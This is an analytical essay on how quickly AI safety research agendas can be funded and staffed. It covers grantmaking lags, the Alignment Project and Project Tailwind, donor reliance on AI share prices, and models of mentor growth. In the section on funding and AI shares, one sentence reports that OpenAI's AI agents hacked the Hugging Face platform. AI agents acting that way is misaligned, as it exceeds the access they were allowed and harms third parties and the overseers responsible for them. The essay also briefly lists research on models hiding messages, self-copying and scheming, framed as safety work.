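# How quickly promising AI safety research agendas can be scaled up

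## Small early funding and the assumption of fast expansion later

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Its research agendas are lines of work that each have a shared problem, a set of methods and a theory of how the results would make AI safer. For example, in debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, on the theory that a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one. In sparse coding, researchers break a neural network's internal activity into separate features that each match a concept a person can recognise.

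Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists about 70 agendas. On the survey's *Methodology* page, Arb Research concedes that the boundaries are messy, since similar methods, similar aims or just a group of collaborators around a leader can make something an agenda. Most of the agendas are small. Arb Research estimates that 1 to 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person's full working time) work on testing whether models can hide messages in their output, 10 to 20 on testing whether they can copy themselves, and 30 to 60 on testing whether they scheme against their overseers. The big exception is the everyday tuning of models inside AI companies, which has more than 500 FTEs.

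Researchers do not know which of these agendas will work. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he does not know which agendas in his own portfolio will work, and that he thinks the AI companies do not know either. Some funders and strategists therefore propose to seed many agendas, funding each at a small scale (a few people or fewer) to learn whether it deserves more, and then scale up the most promising. A scale-up is a several-fold increase in an agenda's people, money or computing power within a few years.

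*The Alignment Project* is a fairly clear example of small early funding with only vague plans for later expansion. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the fund in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, chosen from over 800 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The funders say they may consider larger projects in the future, but UK AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

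Timaeus is an example of early funding followed by plans for fast expansion. This small organisation applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. *When you donate can matter more than where* quotes its founder, Jesse Hoogland, as saying that its first research money came from the grant platform Manifund and let the team start months earlier. In 2026, people from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team founded Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalent staff within two years.

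### Why start small

Funding agendas at a small scale first can save money because most agendas fail, small tests are cheap, and the remaining money can go to the agendas that test best. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder faces 20 agendas, that two of them would succeed at full scale, and that full scale costs $20 million each. Funding all 20 at full scale costs $400 million. Seeding each with $1 million and then expanding the best four costs $20 million plus $80 million, or $100 million in total. But the funder gets both successes at this lower cost only if both agendas rank among the best four after the seed stage.

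Diminishing returns strengthen the case for spreading early money widely. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled them in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He suggested that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each tenfold increase in resources then raises that chance by about the same amount, and the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total the problem will receive. If the model holds for agendas, an extra dollar does ten times as much for an agenda that will receive $1 million in total as for an equally important one that will receive $10 million.

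Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* traces the idea of holding money back to earlier research outside AI on the "patient philanthropist", who invests now in order to give more later, although the paper itself favours spending more now. Waiting also produces less information than one might think. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argued that donors are likely to be wiser in a year mainly because people will have tried things in the meantime. The seed budget pays for the work that produces the evidence donors are waiting for, so if that budget is very small, the evidence arrives slowly.

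Some funders skip the small stage when they feel sure enough. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, under the principle that it should "bet big from the start" where its conviction is high (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Resolution itself still follows the logic of seed funding, but with much larger sums. It is a portfolio of bets that its founders write could all fail, and they sought $100–150 million at first while preparing to raise at least ten times more if the early exploration goes well.

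### The lag, in five steps

Giving an agenda a little funding early and expanding it later works only if the expansion is fast enough. The lag between the first good evidence for the agenda and a result that AI developers can use must be shorter than the time left before very capable AI arrives.

The lag is roughly a sum:

lag = recognition + funding + staffing + research + adoption

Recognition is the time until funders notice the evidence and believe it. Funding is the time they take to decide on a grant and pay it. Staffing is the time needed to find, hire and train people. Research is the time the work itself takes, and adoption is the time an AI developer needs to build the result into how it trains or monitors its models.

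Suppose recognition takes 0.5 years, funding 0.25, staffing 1.5, research 2 and adoption 0.5, for a total of 4.75 years. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements. If the deadline is three years away, a funder who waits for good evidence before starting to expand will be 1.75 years late.

| Illustrative case | Recognition | Funding | Staffing | Research | Adoption | Total (years) |
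|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done in advance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Grant approved in 12 days | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.53 |
| Staff already in place | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Staff in place, half the research done | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The example's 12-day funding time comes from a real case, the approval by Coefficient Giving of a $10 million grant for a new institute for mathematicians, counted from the first conversation. In the example, this speed saves less than three months because funding was already the shortest step. Having the staff ready saves far more time, but the result still arrives three months late. It arrives on time only if the staffing and part of the research have already been done with early funding.

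The true lag can be shorter than this sum because steps can overlap. For instance, the first hires can start experiments while recruitment continues. But the example counts from the first good evidence, so it leaves out the time needed to produce that evidence with the seed grant. If that takes a year, the result comes 5.75 years after the seed grant.

How much time is left? Irving's most likely date for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is two to three years away, though he allows that it could take ten. The philosopher Toby Ord is much less sure. In *Broad Timelines* (2026) he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. On those numbers the chance that the deadline falls inside a 4.75-year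 lag is somewhere above 10% and below 50%, so the plan probably has time to work but could easily fail. Ord also reports the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median is 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If Kokotajlo is right, a lag of 4.75 years that starts in late 2026 is more likely than not to end too late. (The three thresholds differ, so the dates are only loosely comparable.)

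Irving doubts that a funder who starts slowly will get a clear signal that the deadline is close and it is time to expand fast. He expects people outside the companies to still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent model. This uncertainty is also one of his reasons for not moving everything onto a single bet when time looks short. However, he thinks some theoretical problems could see progress in six months or a year if the mathematics turns out to be shallow. With a one-year research step, the example takes 3.75 years, which is still too long for a three-year deadline unless the staff are already in place.

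### Ord's argument about early and late work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) examines how the value of an hour's work against an existential risk depends on when someone does it. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster. Ord's question is a more general form of the question of which work a funder should pay for before the evidence is available.

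His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to get a grip on it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk or another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. The same labour, later on, would have been better aimed. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools. (The modern version of the tools argument is that funders should wait until AI systems can do the research cheaply.)

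Against this he sets four kinds of work that gain from being early:

- Course setting, i.e. finding out that a movement is heading the wrong way and turning it. An early correction saves more wasted effort.
- Self-improvement, such as education or a better-run organisation, which pays off in every later year.
- Growth, through invested money or through recruiting people who recruit others. Ord guessed that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work.
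- Work with serial depth, where each stage must be complete before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper.

He was least certain about serial depth. Examples from business suggested to him a time scale of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how this compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem. Overall, he advised favouring course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade and leaving most of the research on specific risks until afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect or keeps a movement alive. A seed grant fits the exception well, because much of its value lies in what funders learn from it about where to go next.

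Ord's advice leaned on a long horizon. He cited a survey of 174 experts with a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the top researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Cotton-Barratt replied the following year that an uncertain deadline favours more direct research early on. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, so each unit of their work counts for more. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI within 20 years with one aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away, by multiplying three ratios, for which he took median guesses from colleagues:

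- 0.22 for how likely the early scenario is relative to the late one;
- 1.5 for how much better people can see what the early scenario needs;
- 10 for how much more total work the late scenario will receive.

The product is 3.3, so work for the early scenario came out about three times as valuable as work for the late one. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that all work attracts further work at an exponential rate, work for the late scenario was about one and a half times as valuable. The guesses came from a handful of people and varied widely, and he would not take the output at face value. The direction of the first result is still informative, and the deadlines that people now discuss are much closer than his 20-year cut-off.

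In Ord's categories, staffing, one of the five steps of the lag, is mostly growth and self-improvement. Ord considered general-purpose resources such as money and supporters especially resistant to nearsightedness, because they can go wherever they turn out to matter. Trained researchers are somewhat similar, at least when their skills carry over from one agenda to another. So a funder who cannot yet tell which agenda will win can still start on staffing, the second-longest step. Research is harder to fund in advance, since work on the wrong agenda may be worth little. But where research has many steps that must be done in sequence, late money cannot fully make up for a late start. In 2026 Ord listed foundational research, PhDs, new research fields and the training of students among the things that pay off well only after a number of years.

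### Growing one agenda and growing the field

Even a field that starts early is limited by its absorptive capacity, which is the amount of new money or people it can take in per year without a large fall in the value of each addition. Coefficient Giving says that organisations need "calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", and concludes that money today is worth more to them than money in two years. *We need unhobbled donors* goes further and argues that giving too early is a much smaller mistake for donors than giving too late.

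An agenda can grow much faster than the field as a whole by hiring researchers from other agendas. Resolution's founders name the shortage of experienced researchers as one of the bottlenecks to spending money well, and accept that their own recruiting may worsen it. They also have no current plans to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. When such an organisation hires ten people from other safety groups, its agendas grow but the total number of safety researchers stays the same. This may still be worthwhile if the agendas those people left were weaker.

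*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical field at about 300 FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025. This is probably an undercount, as one reader thought that dozens of organisations were missing. The *Methodology* page estimates growth of around 20% a year, and at that rate a field of 600 adds about 260 people in two years. One organisation of Resolution's planned size would need the equivalent of 15% to 30% of them. Five such organisations would need 200 to 400 people, which could be more than the whole field adds in that time. Some of the newcomers may also lack the experience that Resolution wants.

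A funder can probably expand one successful agenda quickly by moving people who already work on safety onto it. Expanding several at once requires the whole field to grow first, which depends heavily on how many newcomers experienced researchers can train.

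## How funders recognise a promising agenda and pay for it

Before an agenda can grow, someone has to notice that it is going well, believe the evidence and pay for more. Grantmakers, the staff who find and assess projects on behalf of donors, do most of this work. How long they take depends a lot on what evidence they accept and how many grantmakers there are.

### What counts as promising

AI safety grantmakers rely much less on calculation than grantmakers in some other areas of charity, who can estimate how much good a dollar does. According to the 80,000 Hours guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they mostly combine personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the outcomes of similar past grants. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author, so this is an insider's description.) They are paying for the absence of a catastrophe,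 which is nearly impossible to measure. In Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its 2026 call for founders, the staff warn applicants that nonprofits lack the revenue signal available to startup investors, and that experts in the field disagree on fundamental assumptions.

So funders use substitutes, the most concrete of which is a measurable result, such as reducing a model's rate of deceptive answers on a test from 20% to 2% with a new training method. But this only shows that the method works on that test and that model. The model may have learned to recognise the test, or the method may stop working on more capable systems, which matter most.

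The more often bad agendas produce impressive early results, the less such a result should sway a funder. In the earlier example, two of 20 agendas would succeed at full scale. If a good agenda produces an impressive early result 80% of the time and a bad one does so 20% of the time, an average of 1.6 good agendas and 3.6 bad ones will look impressive. An agenda with such a result therefore has only a 31% chance of being good. If a second team repeats the work and its errors are independent of the first team's, an average of 1.28 good agendas and 0.72 bad ones will look impressive both times, so an agenda that does has a 64% chance of being good.

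These percentages are invented, but they show why replication is worth paying for. If the second team uses the same test and the same small models, though, a flaw in the test will mislead both teams, and the chance stays close to 31%. A funder who waits for replication also takes longer to recognise a promising agenda.

Applicants' track records are quicker to check. 80,000 Hours suggests asking people who have worked closely with the applicants, since applicants may skew what they tell a funder. But newcomers have no record. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a side project run by some students. It grew into MATS, a research training programme whose first cohort had five fellows and whose cohorts now have around 100. A funder who insisted on a track record would not have funded it. But people retell this story because the project succeeded, and it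 doesn't show how many similar student projects were funded and failed.

Funders also rely on expert endorsement. Experts often disagree, so the grantmaker must know enough to decide whom to trust. In a small field, five favourable opinions may all derive from one respected person's view, in which case they provide little more evidence than one opinion would.

When a grantmaker finds an unfunded project that looks good, other funders may have already turned it down for good reasons, a problem called adverse selection. They may also never have seen it. 80,000 Hours argues that philanthropy is not an efficient market and that many opportunities are hard to spot.

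Some critics want AI safety funders to adopt written scoring criteria, as many traditional foundations do, so that applicants can see what a funder values and grantmakers can't rely only on their own tastes. This would probably make funding decisions more consistent, but it would do less to make them accurate, because nobody yet knows which criteria predict that an alignment agenda will work.

### The Alignment Project's first round

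The UK's Alignment Project used stated criteria to choose among about 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that these came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Institute staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101, or about one in eight. The shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute's team on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding, about three in five of those shortlisted.

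Meanwhile, new partners added £12 million to the fund, which had opened with just over £15 million. At the average grant of about £450,000, the original money would have paid for some 33 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the new money. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution did not change the selection process but increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund could support in that round. So for a while UK AISI had more good proposals than it could afford.

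The size of the shortfall after the new money arrived is unclear. It was about £18 million (roughly $25 million) if all 41 unsuccessful finalists deserved an average grant, but it may have been zero if the reviewers turned them down on quality. Even $25 million is small next to the $352 million that another funder, Coefficient Giving, committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone.

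The round was also fairly slow. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) listed a deadline of 10 September 2025, a one-week first sift and decisions by 19 November. UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, five months after the deadline, though the winners may have heard earlier. Five months is about 0.4 years, compared with the 0.25 years assumed for the funding step in the earlier example.

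Teams that missed the deadline faced a longer wait. A team that got its first good result in October 2025, for example, would have had to wait for the next round. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. That round later became unlikely, although UK AISI still expects to run other academic grant programmes. Even if a fund reliably opens once a year, a team with new results waits six months on average for the next deadline, which is longer than the five months this round took to assess. A funder that accepts proposals all year could remove this delay without assessing them any faster.

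### Whether good proposals are scarce

Open Philanthropy's experience looked quite different. Some months before its 2025 call for proposals, Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers for technical AI safety, wrote that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back its grants for a year or two. It lacked capacity partly because it had trouble hiring technical grantmakers. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, he wrote, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent, shovel-ready grants it found.

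This is fairly consistent with the 800 applications to the Alignment Project, because most of them were not excellent and ready. The first sift removed seven out of eight, and the timetable allowed the remaining applicants four weeks to improve their applications with the institute's help. If Favaloro had looked at all 800 on the day of the deadline, he might have found few that he could fund immediately.

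The applicants were probably different people as well. UK AISI wanted researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before", and its winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study rules and incentives. A funder asking around the existing safety community for missed opportunities was unlikely to find such people. A funded open call also prompts people to write new proposals, so a search for ready projects will undercount what a call could bring in.

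The two funders did differ in how far money limited them. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). UK AISI had vetted projects that its original budget could not cover. If both accounts are right, a large funder could have saved several months by funding the next projects on another funder's list, as OpenAI in effect did.

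By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was writing that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. This is compatible with Favaloro's remark if ideas are plentiful but few come with a capable team. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lets anyone propose a project through its Launch Sequence programme without offering to run it. The institute pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, then helps to find funding and someone to lead the work.

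*We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of a new public database of funding opportunities, argues that established funders are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. It adds that everyone else may have to fill in five slightly different forms for five funders, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a project is fully funded or will close without another $30,000. The founders have an interest in this claim because their product would fill the gap, but such a gap would matter here because seed-stage agendas are small almost by definition. Some small projects do get money quickly through Manifund, a platform where everything is public. Individual donors' delegates there make their own decisions and can process grants in days, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

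### The number of grantmakers

According to a rough estimate from March 2026, the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. A looser count that includes programme leaders and advisers gives 70 to 90. If the field spends a little over $1 billion in 2026, each full-time equivalent in the narrower count would handle about $17 million to $33 million.

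Funders' staff spend a good part of their time reading proposals. At two hours per proposal, 800 applications take 1,600 hours, most of one person's working year, before anyone has called a referee. When funders are short of staff, they leave decent proposals in a queue or reject them because nobody has time to look at them properly.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He thinks that without that hire the money would usually "sit in an account for another year". If this is right, one unfilled post can delay funding for a group of projects by a year. Muehlhauser was trying to recruit people when he said this, so he may have overstated the effect. But Coefficient Giving also paused an open call on AI governance, partly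 to free staff for other work, which is consistent with his claim.

That other work is active grantmaking, in which the grantmaker decides what the field lacks and looks for someone to build it. In passive grantmaking, the grantmaker only assesses the proposals that applicants send. For example, Julian Hazell, while at Coefficient Giving, noticed that fellowships had done well in AI safety and suggested that a policy research institute start one. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead.

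Active grantmaking can shorten the recognition step a lot, since the grantmaker may already be following a line of work when the first good evidence appears. It also helps when researchers have other options. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about a seed grant for two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start a new organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant would probably not have happened if her team had been slower. But agendas that no grantmaker has time to follow get less attention, and the portfolio depends more on the interests of a few dozen people.

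Funders can also get more done with the staff they have. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, and investigations are shorter. The funder cites the 12-day approval mentioned earlier as an example of the result. That grant went to Jacob Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, so an unknown team would probably wait longer. Coefficient Giving still says limited staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more.

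Hiring more grantmakers would help, but it is slow too. Grantmaking has few formal training routes, and funders are very selective about who directs millions of dollars. Many of the people who meet their standards could also run a research team or found an organisation, so hiring them as grantmakers leaves fewer people for those roles.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public campaign of active grantmaking that calls for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Its premise, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, is that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". Besides taking applications, Coefficient Giving is setting up a network of talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with partner organisations.

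The money comes in three sizes:

- Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million, for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team.
- Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million, for 18 to 36 months of launching and growing an organisation.
- Scale grants of $20 million to $200 million or more, for exceptional founding teams or for organisations with a strong record.

A team that used the full period of its first two grants would reach the third after 27 to 54 months, which is far too slow if the deadline is three years away. Coefficient Giving therefore lets grantees apply for the next size whenever the work is going well. Its example is a team that moves from pre-seed to seed within three months. If that team needed another year to earn a scale grant, it would get there in 15 months. This rule probably saves more time than quick decisions do, since a quick decision saves only a few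 weeks, compared with the year or more between grants.

A funding decision made after three months relies heavily on thin evidence. By then a team can have tested a few ideas and hired one or two people, but anyone else has seldom had time to replicate a result, so the funder is mostly betting on the founders.

Applicants send a written submission, promising candidates are invited to a short pitch meeting, and a rapid decision should follow. To manage volume, Coefficient Giving automatically removes submissions that are not directly relevant to catastrophic risks from AI or that its software flags as AI-generated. It does not expect to answer everyone and may close the call if too many people apply. These measures are sensible because staff time is scarce, but the filters could reject a good founder who writes badly, or with the help of AI, before anyone reads the idea. It is too early to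 tell whether the call finds good founders who would not have come forward anyway.

### New money and its link to AI share prices

Funding could soon grow much faster than the number of grantmakers. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spoke of "$40-ish billion" a year in new philanthropy from AI wealth in an interview for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The figure rests on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spend 10% of that a year, they give away $37 billion.

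The estimate depends on both companies listing, their shares holding their value, and the donors spending quickly. At 5% a year, the usual minimum for private foundations in the US, the sum would be $18.5 billion. The estimate covers every cause from global health to animal welfare, and Berger did not say how much would go to AI safety. He said he had "basically no idea" how much his own organisation would receive, because Anthropic's donors are just a group of individuals.

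Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At the listing price, the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier ones, although he told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe".

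If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year. If each new grantmaker moves $30 million to $100 million, as Muehlhauser suggests, the field would need 20 to 67 more of them, which could mean doubling the current number. Without them, much of the new funding would be delayed. Donors could avoid some of this delay by giving very large sums to a few organisations, but then fewer agendas would get early funding.

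The amount employees and founders can give also depends on the share price. AI stocks fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the Nasdaq Composite had dropped 5.5% on 5 November, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic still listed at a record valuation despite the November drop, so the sell-off has not cancelled the windfall, but the sum could change considerably before most employees can give. If Anthropic's shares fell by a quarter, the founders' pledge would shrink from $112 billion to $84 billion.

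Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a safety lab that helped OpenAI investigate its own AI agents after they hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Groups that check AI companies may be less independent if they rely on donors whose fortunes rise with those companies' success, and the money could also vanish quickly.

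This dependence on AI shares may partly be a useful hedge, but only as far as share prices follow technical progress. If AI progress stalls, shares should fall, and safety research also becomes less urgent. If progress speeds up, shares should rise and provide money when the field needs it most. Investors in autumn 2026, however, were worrying about financing and returns on spending, and neither worry implies that dangerous AI is further away. A crash caused by high borrowing costs could cut safety budgets while the models keep improving.

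The harm would be greatest for organisations that are scaling up. A lab that triples its staff because it expects gifts has to pay the salaries even if the gifts don't come. Multi-year grants give some protection, such as the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended for the research group Epoch AI.

Many of these funders and charities have already lived through the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his fortune and received a 25-year prison sentence for cryptocurrency fraud. He had been a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has supported AI safety for years. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Coefficient Giving has widened its donor base. Its co-founder Cari Tuna told Stanford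 PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that it directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. But having more donors gives little protection if most of them hold shares in the same few AI companies, and Moskovitz was himself an early investor in Anthropic.

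## How the supply of mentors limits growth

An agenda with plenty of money still needs people who can do the research, and most researchers learn the work from mentors, who are experienced enough to choose problems and supervise others. The number of mentors an agenda has today limits how many newcomers it can train, and therefore how many mentors it will have in a few years.

### Why research skill needs supervision

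Courses and papers can teach a newcomer to train a model, run a standard test and analyse the results. They are much worse at teaching research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Papers mostly describe the experiments that worked, so a reader rarely sees the ideas that a good researcher dropped. A newcomer who works alone also gets feedback slowly. If she spends four months on a question that cannot be answered with small models, she can learn from at most three such mistakes a year, and she may never find out which part of the plan was wrong. A mentor who has watched similar projects fail can often point out the flaw in the first meeting.

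Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, calls part of this process "illegible knowledge transfer". He thinks researchers take a long time to train, many drop out along the way, and the training often requires an apprenticeship with one of the few available mentors. Kidd runs an apprenticeship programme, so he has a stake in this view, but PhD training works in much the same way even in sciences with excellent textbooks. But in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that with a few unusually able people the programme's main job is to get out of their way.

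### Managers in growing firms and late software projects

The economist Edith Penrose made a similar argument about companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A firm that wants to expand needs managers to plan the expansion and run the new parts. Managers hired from outside do not yet know the firm or how to work with its other managers, and they learn this mostly by working alongside people who do. The existing managers must therefore split their time between running the firm, planning its growth and training the newcomers. If the firm hires managers faster than the existing ones can train them, it runs less well. Once the newcomers have settled in, they can help with the next expansion, so Penrose's limit applies to how fast a firm can grow and not to how large it can become.

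Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described a short-term version of the problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", because experienced programmers have to stop work to train the new ones and more people need to keep each other informed. Doubling a team from five people to ten raises the number of pairs who may have to talk from 10 to 45.

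Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying, but his law can hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose five programmers take on five newcomers, who produce nothing for three months and each use up 40% of an experienced programmer's time. During those months the team does the work of three people instead of five, so it loses six person-months. Afterwards it does the work of ten and recovers the loss in 1.2 months. If the deadline is four months away, the team would finish more work without the newcomers.

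The communication problem is probably milder for research agendas, because they often divide into separate projects whose teams don't need to talk much. The training problem is worse, because a new researcher takes longer to become useful than a new programmer. If the newcomers in the example needed a year of training instead of three months, the team would break even after about 17 months, which is soon enough for a three-year deadline but too late for a one-year deadline.

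### A model of mentor growth

A small model shows what this means over several years. Suppose a field has S mentors. Each supervises k juniors for τ (tau) years, after which a share p of the juniors become mentors themselves. If no mentors leave, the field then has

S × (1 + kp)

mentors, and it grows by the same factor in every later period.

If 100 mentors each supervise three juniors for three years, and 30% of the juniors become mentors, the field gains 90 mentors, for a total of 190. At that rate, about 24% a year, the field grows tenfold in nearly 11 years. The general formula for this time is τ × ln 10 / ln(1 + kp), where τ is the number of years of supervision, k is the number of juniors per mentor, and p is the fraction of juniors who become mentors. If each mentor can supervise six juniors with the same success rate, the field has 280 mentors after three years and grows tenfold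 in under seven.

| Juniors per mentor (k) | Share who become mentors (p) | Years of training (τ) | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 24% | 10.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 3 | 41% | 6.7 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 3 | 24% | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 9% | 26.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 53% | 5.4 |

The third row is the main reason to doubt that larger groups would speed up growth. A mentor with six juniors instead of three has half as much time for each, and if this halves the share who become mentors, the field grows no faster. Shorter training helps more than larger groups, provided the juniors still learn enough. Halving τ halves the time to tenfold growth, while doubling k cuts it by only 38%. The model also leaves out departures. If 10% of mentors leave in each three-year period, growth falls to about 22% a year and tenfold growth takes nearly 12 years.

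The results look worse for a single agenda. An agenda with two mentors has about four after three years, enough to supervise 11 juniors instead of six. Tripling its mentors in that time through its own training would require each mentor to produce two more, for example by supervising four juniors, half of whom become mentors. For an agenda to grow several-fold within three years, most of its mentors therefore have to come from elsewhere.

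Only k has much data behind it. MATS paired 63 fellows with 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, or about three fellows per mentor. The ratio was 1.7 in the summer 2025 cohort (98 fellows, 57 mentors) and 1.2 in summer 2026 (120 fellows, 100 mentors). But many of these mentors also supervise staff at their own organisations, and several mentors may share a fellow, so the ratios do not measure a mentor's whole supervision load.

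The other values are guesses. The starting number of 100 is a round figure. The closest evidence for p is the careers of fellows who finished MATS before 2025. About 80% of them work in AI safety or security, according to MATS, and 10% co-founded start-ups in the area that are still active. Having a job in the field doesn't make someone a mentor, while founding an organisation often involves directing other people's research, so the true share could be anywhere between these figures. With k = 3 and τ = 3, growing tenfold takes 26 years if p is 0.1 and less than six if p is 0.8.

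Training time depends on what the newcomer already knows. Kidd says fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, looks for mentors as experienced as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. By that standard, someone could go from fellow to mentor within a year, though only mentoring beginners part-time.

*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) says that the number of people MATS's training brings into research grows by 25% a year, almost the same as the model's 24%. This match is mostly luck, since two of the model's inputs are guesses.

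Some teams grow much faster than the model allows. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, twofold. To triple its mentors every year using only its own three-year training, a team would need 27 times as many after three years, so each mentor would have to train 26 others. The largest load Kidd mentioned was 18 people reporting to one manager. A team growing threefold a year must be hiring people who trained elsewhere or giving each supervisor more people, and probably both.

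### What hiring managers told MATS

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks and government bodies, which MATS chose using its own knowledge of the field. Teichman reported his overall impressions without counting answers, so his findings do not show how many interviewees held each view. He also spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical work. The interviews update a round of 31 that yams, Jones and colleagues carried out for MATS in 2024.

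Teichman's main finding is that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others, even when they have the money to hire. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so the organisations look for people who need very little supervision and can contribute straight away. Because they can't risk a bad hire, they rely most on having worked with the candidate themselves, and next on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. They give little weight to a professor's reference because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

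Such caution makes sense for each organisation but is bad for the field. An organisation that hires only independent researchers saves its senior staff time this year but leaves others to train future mentors. If most organisations do the same, k falls and the shortage lasts longer. Funders can partly correct this by paying for training that no single employer wants to provide.

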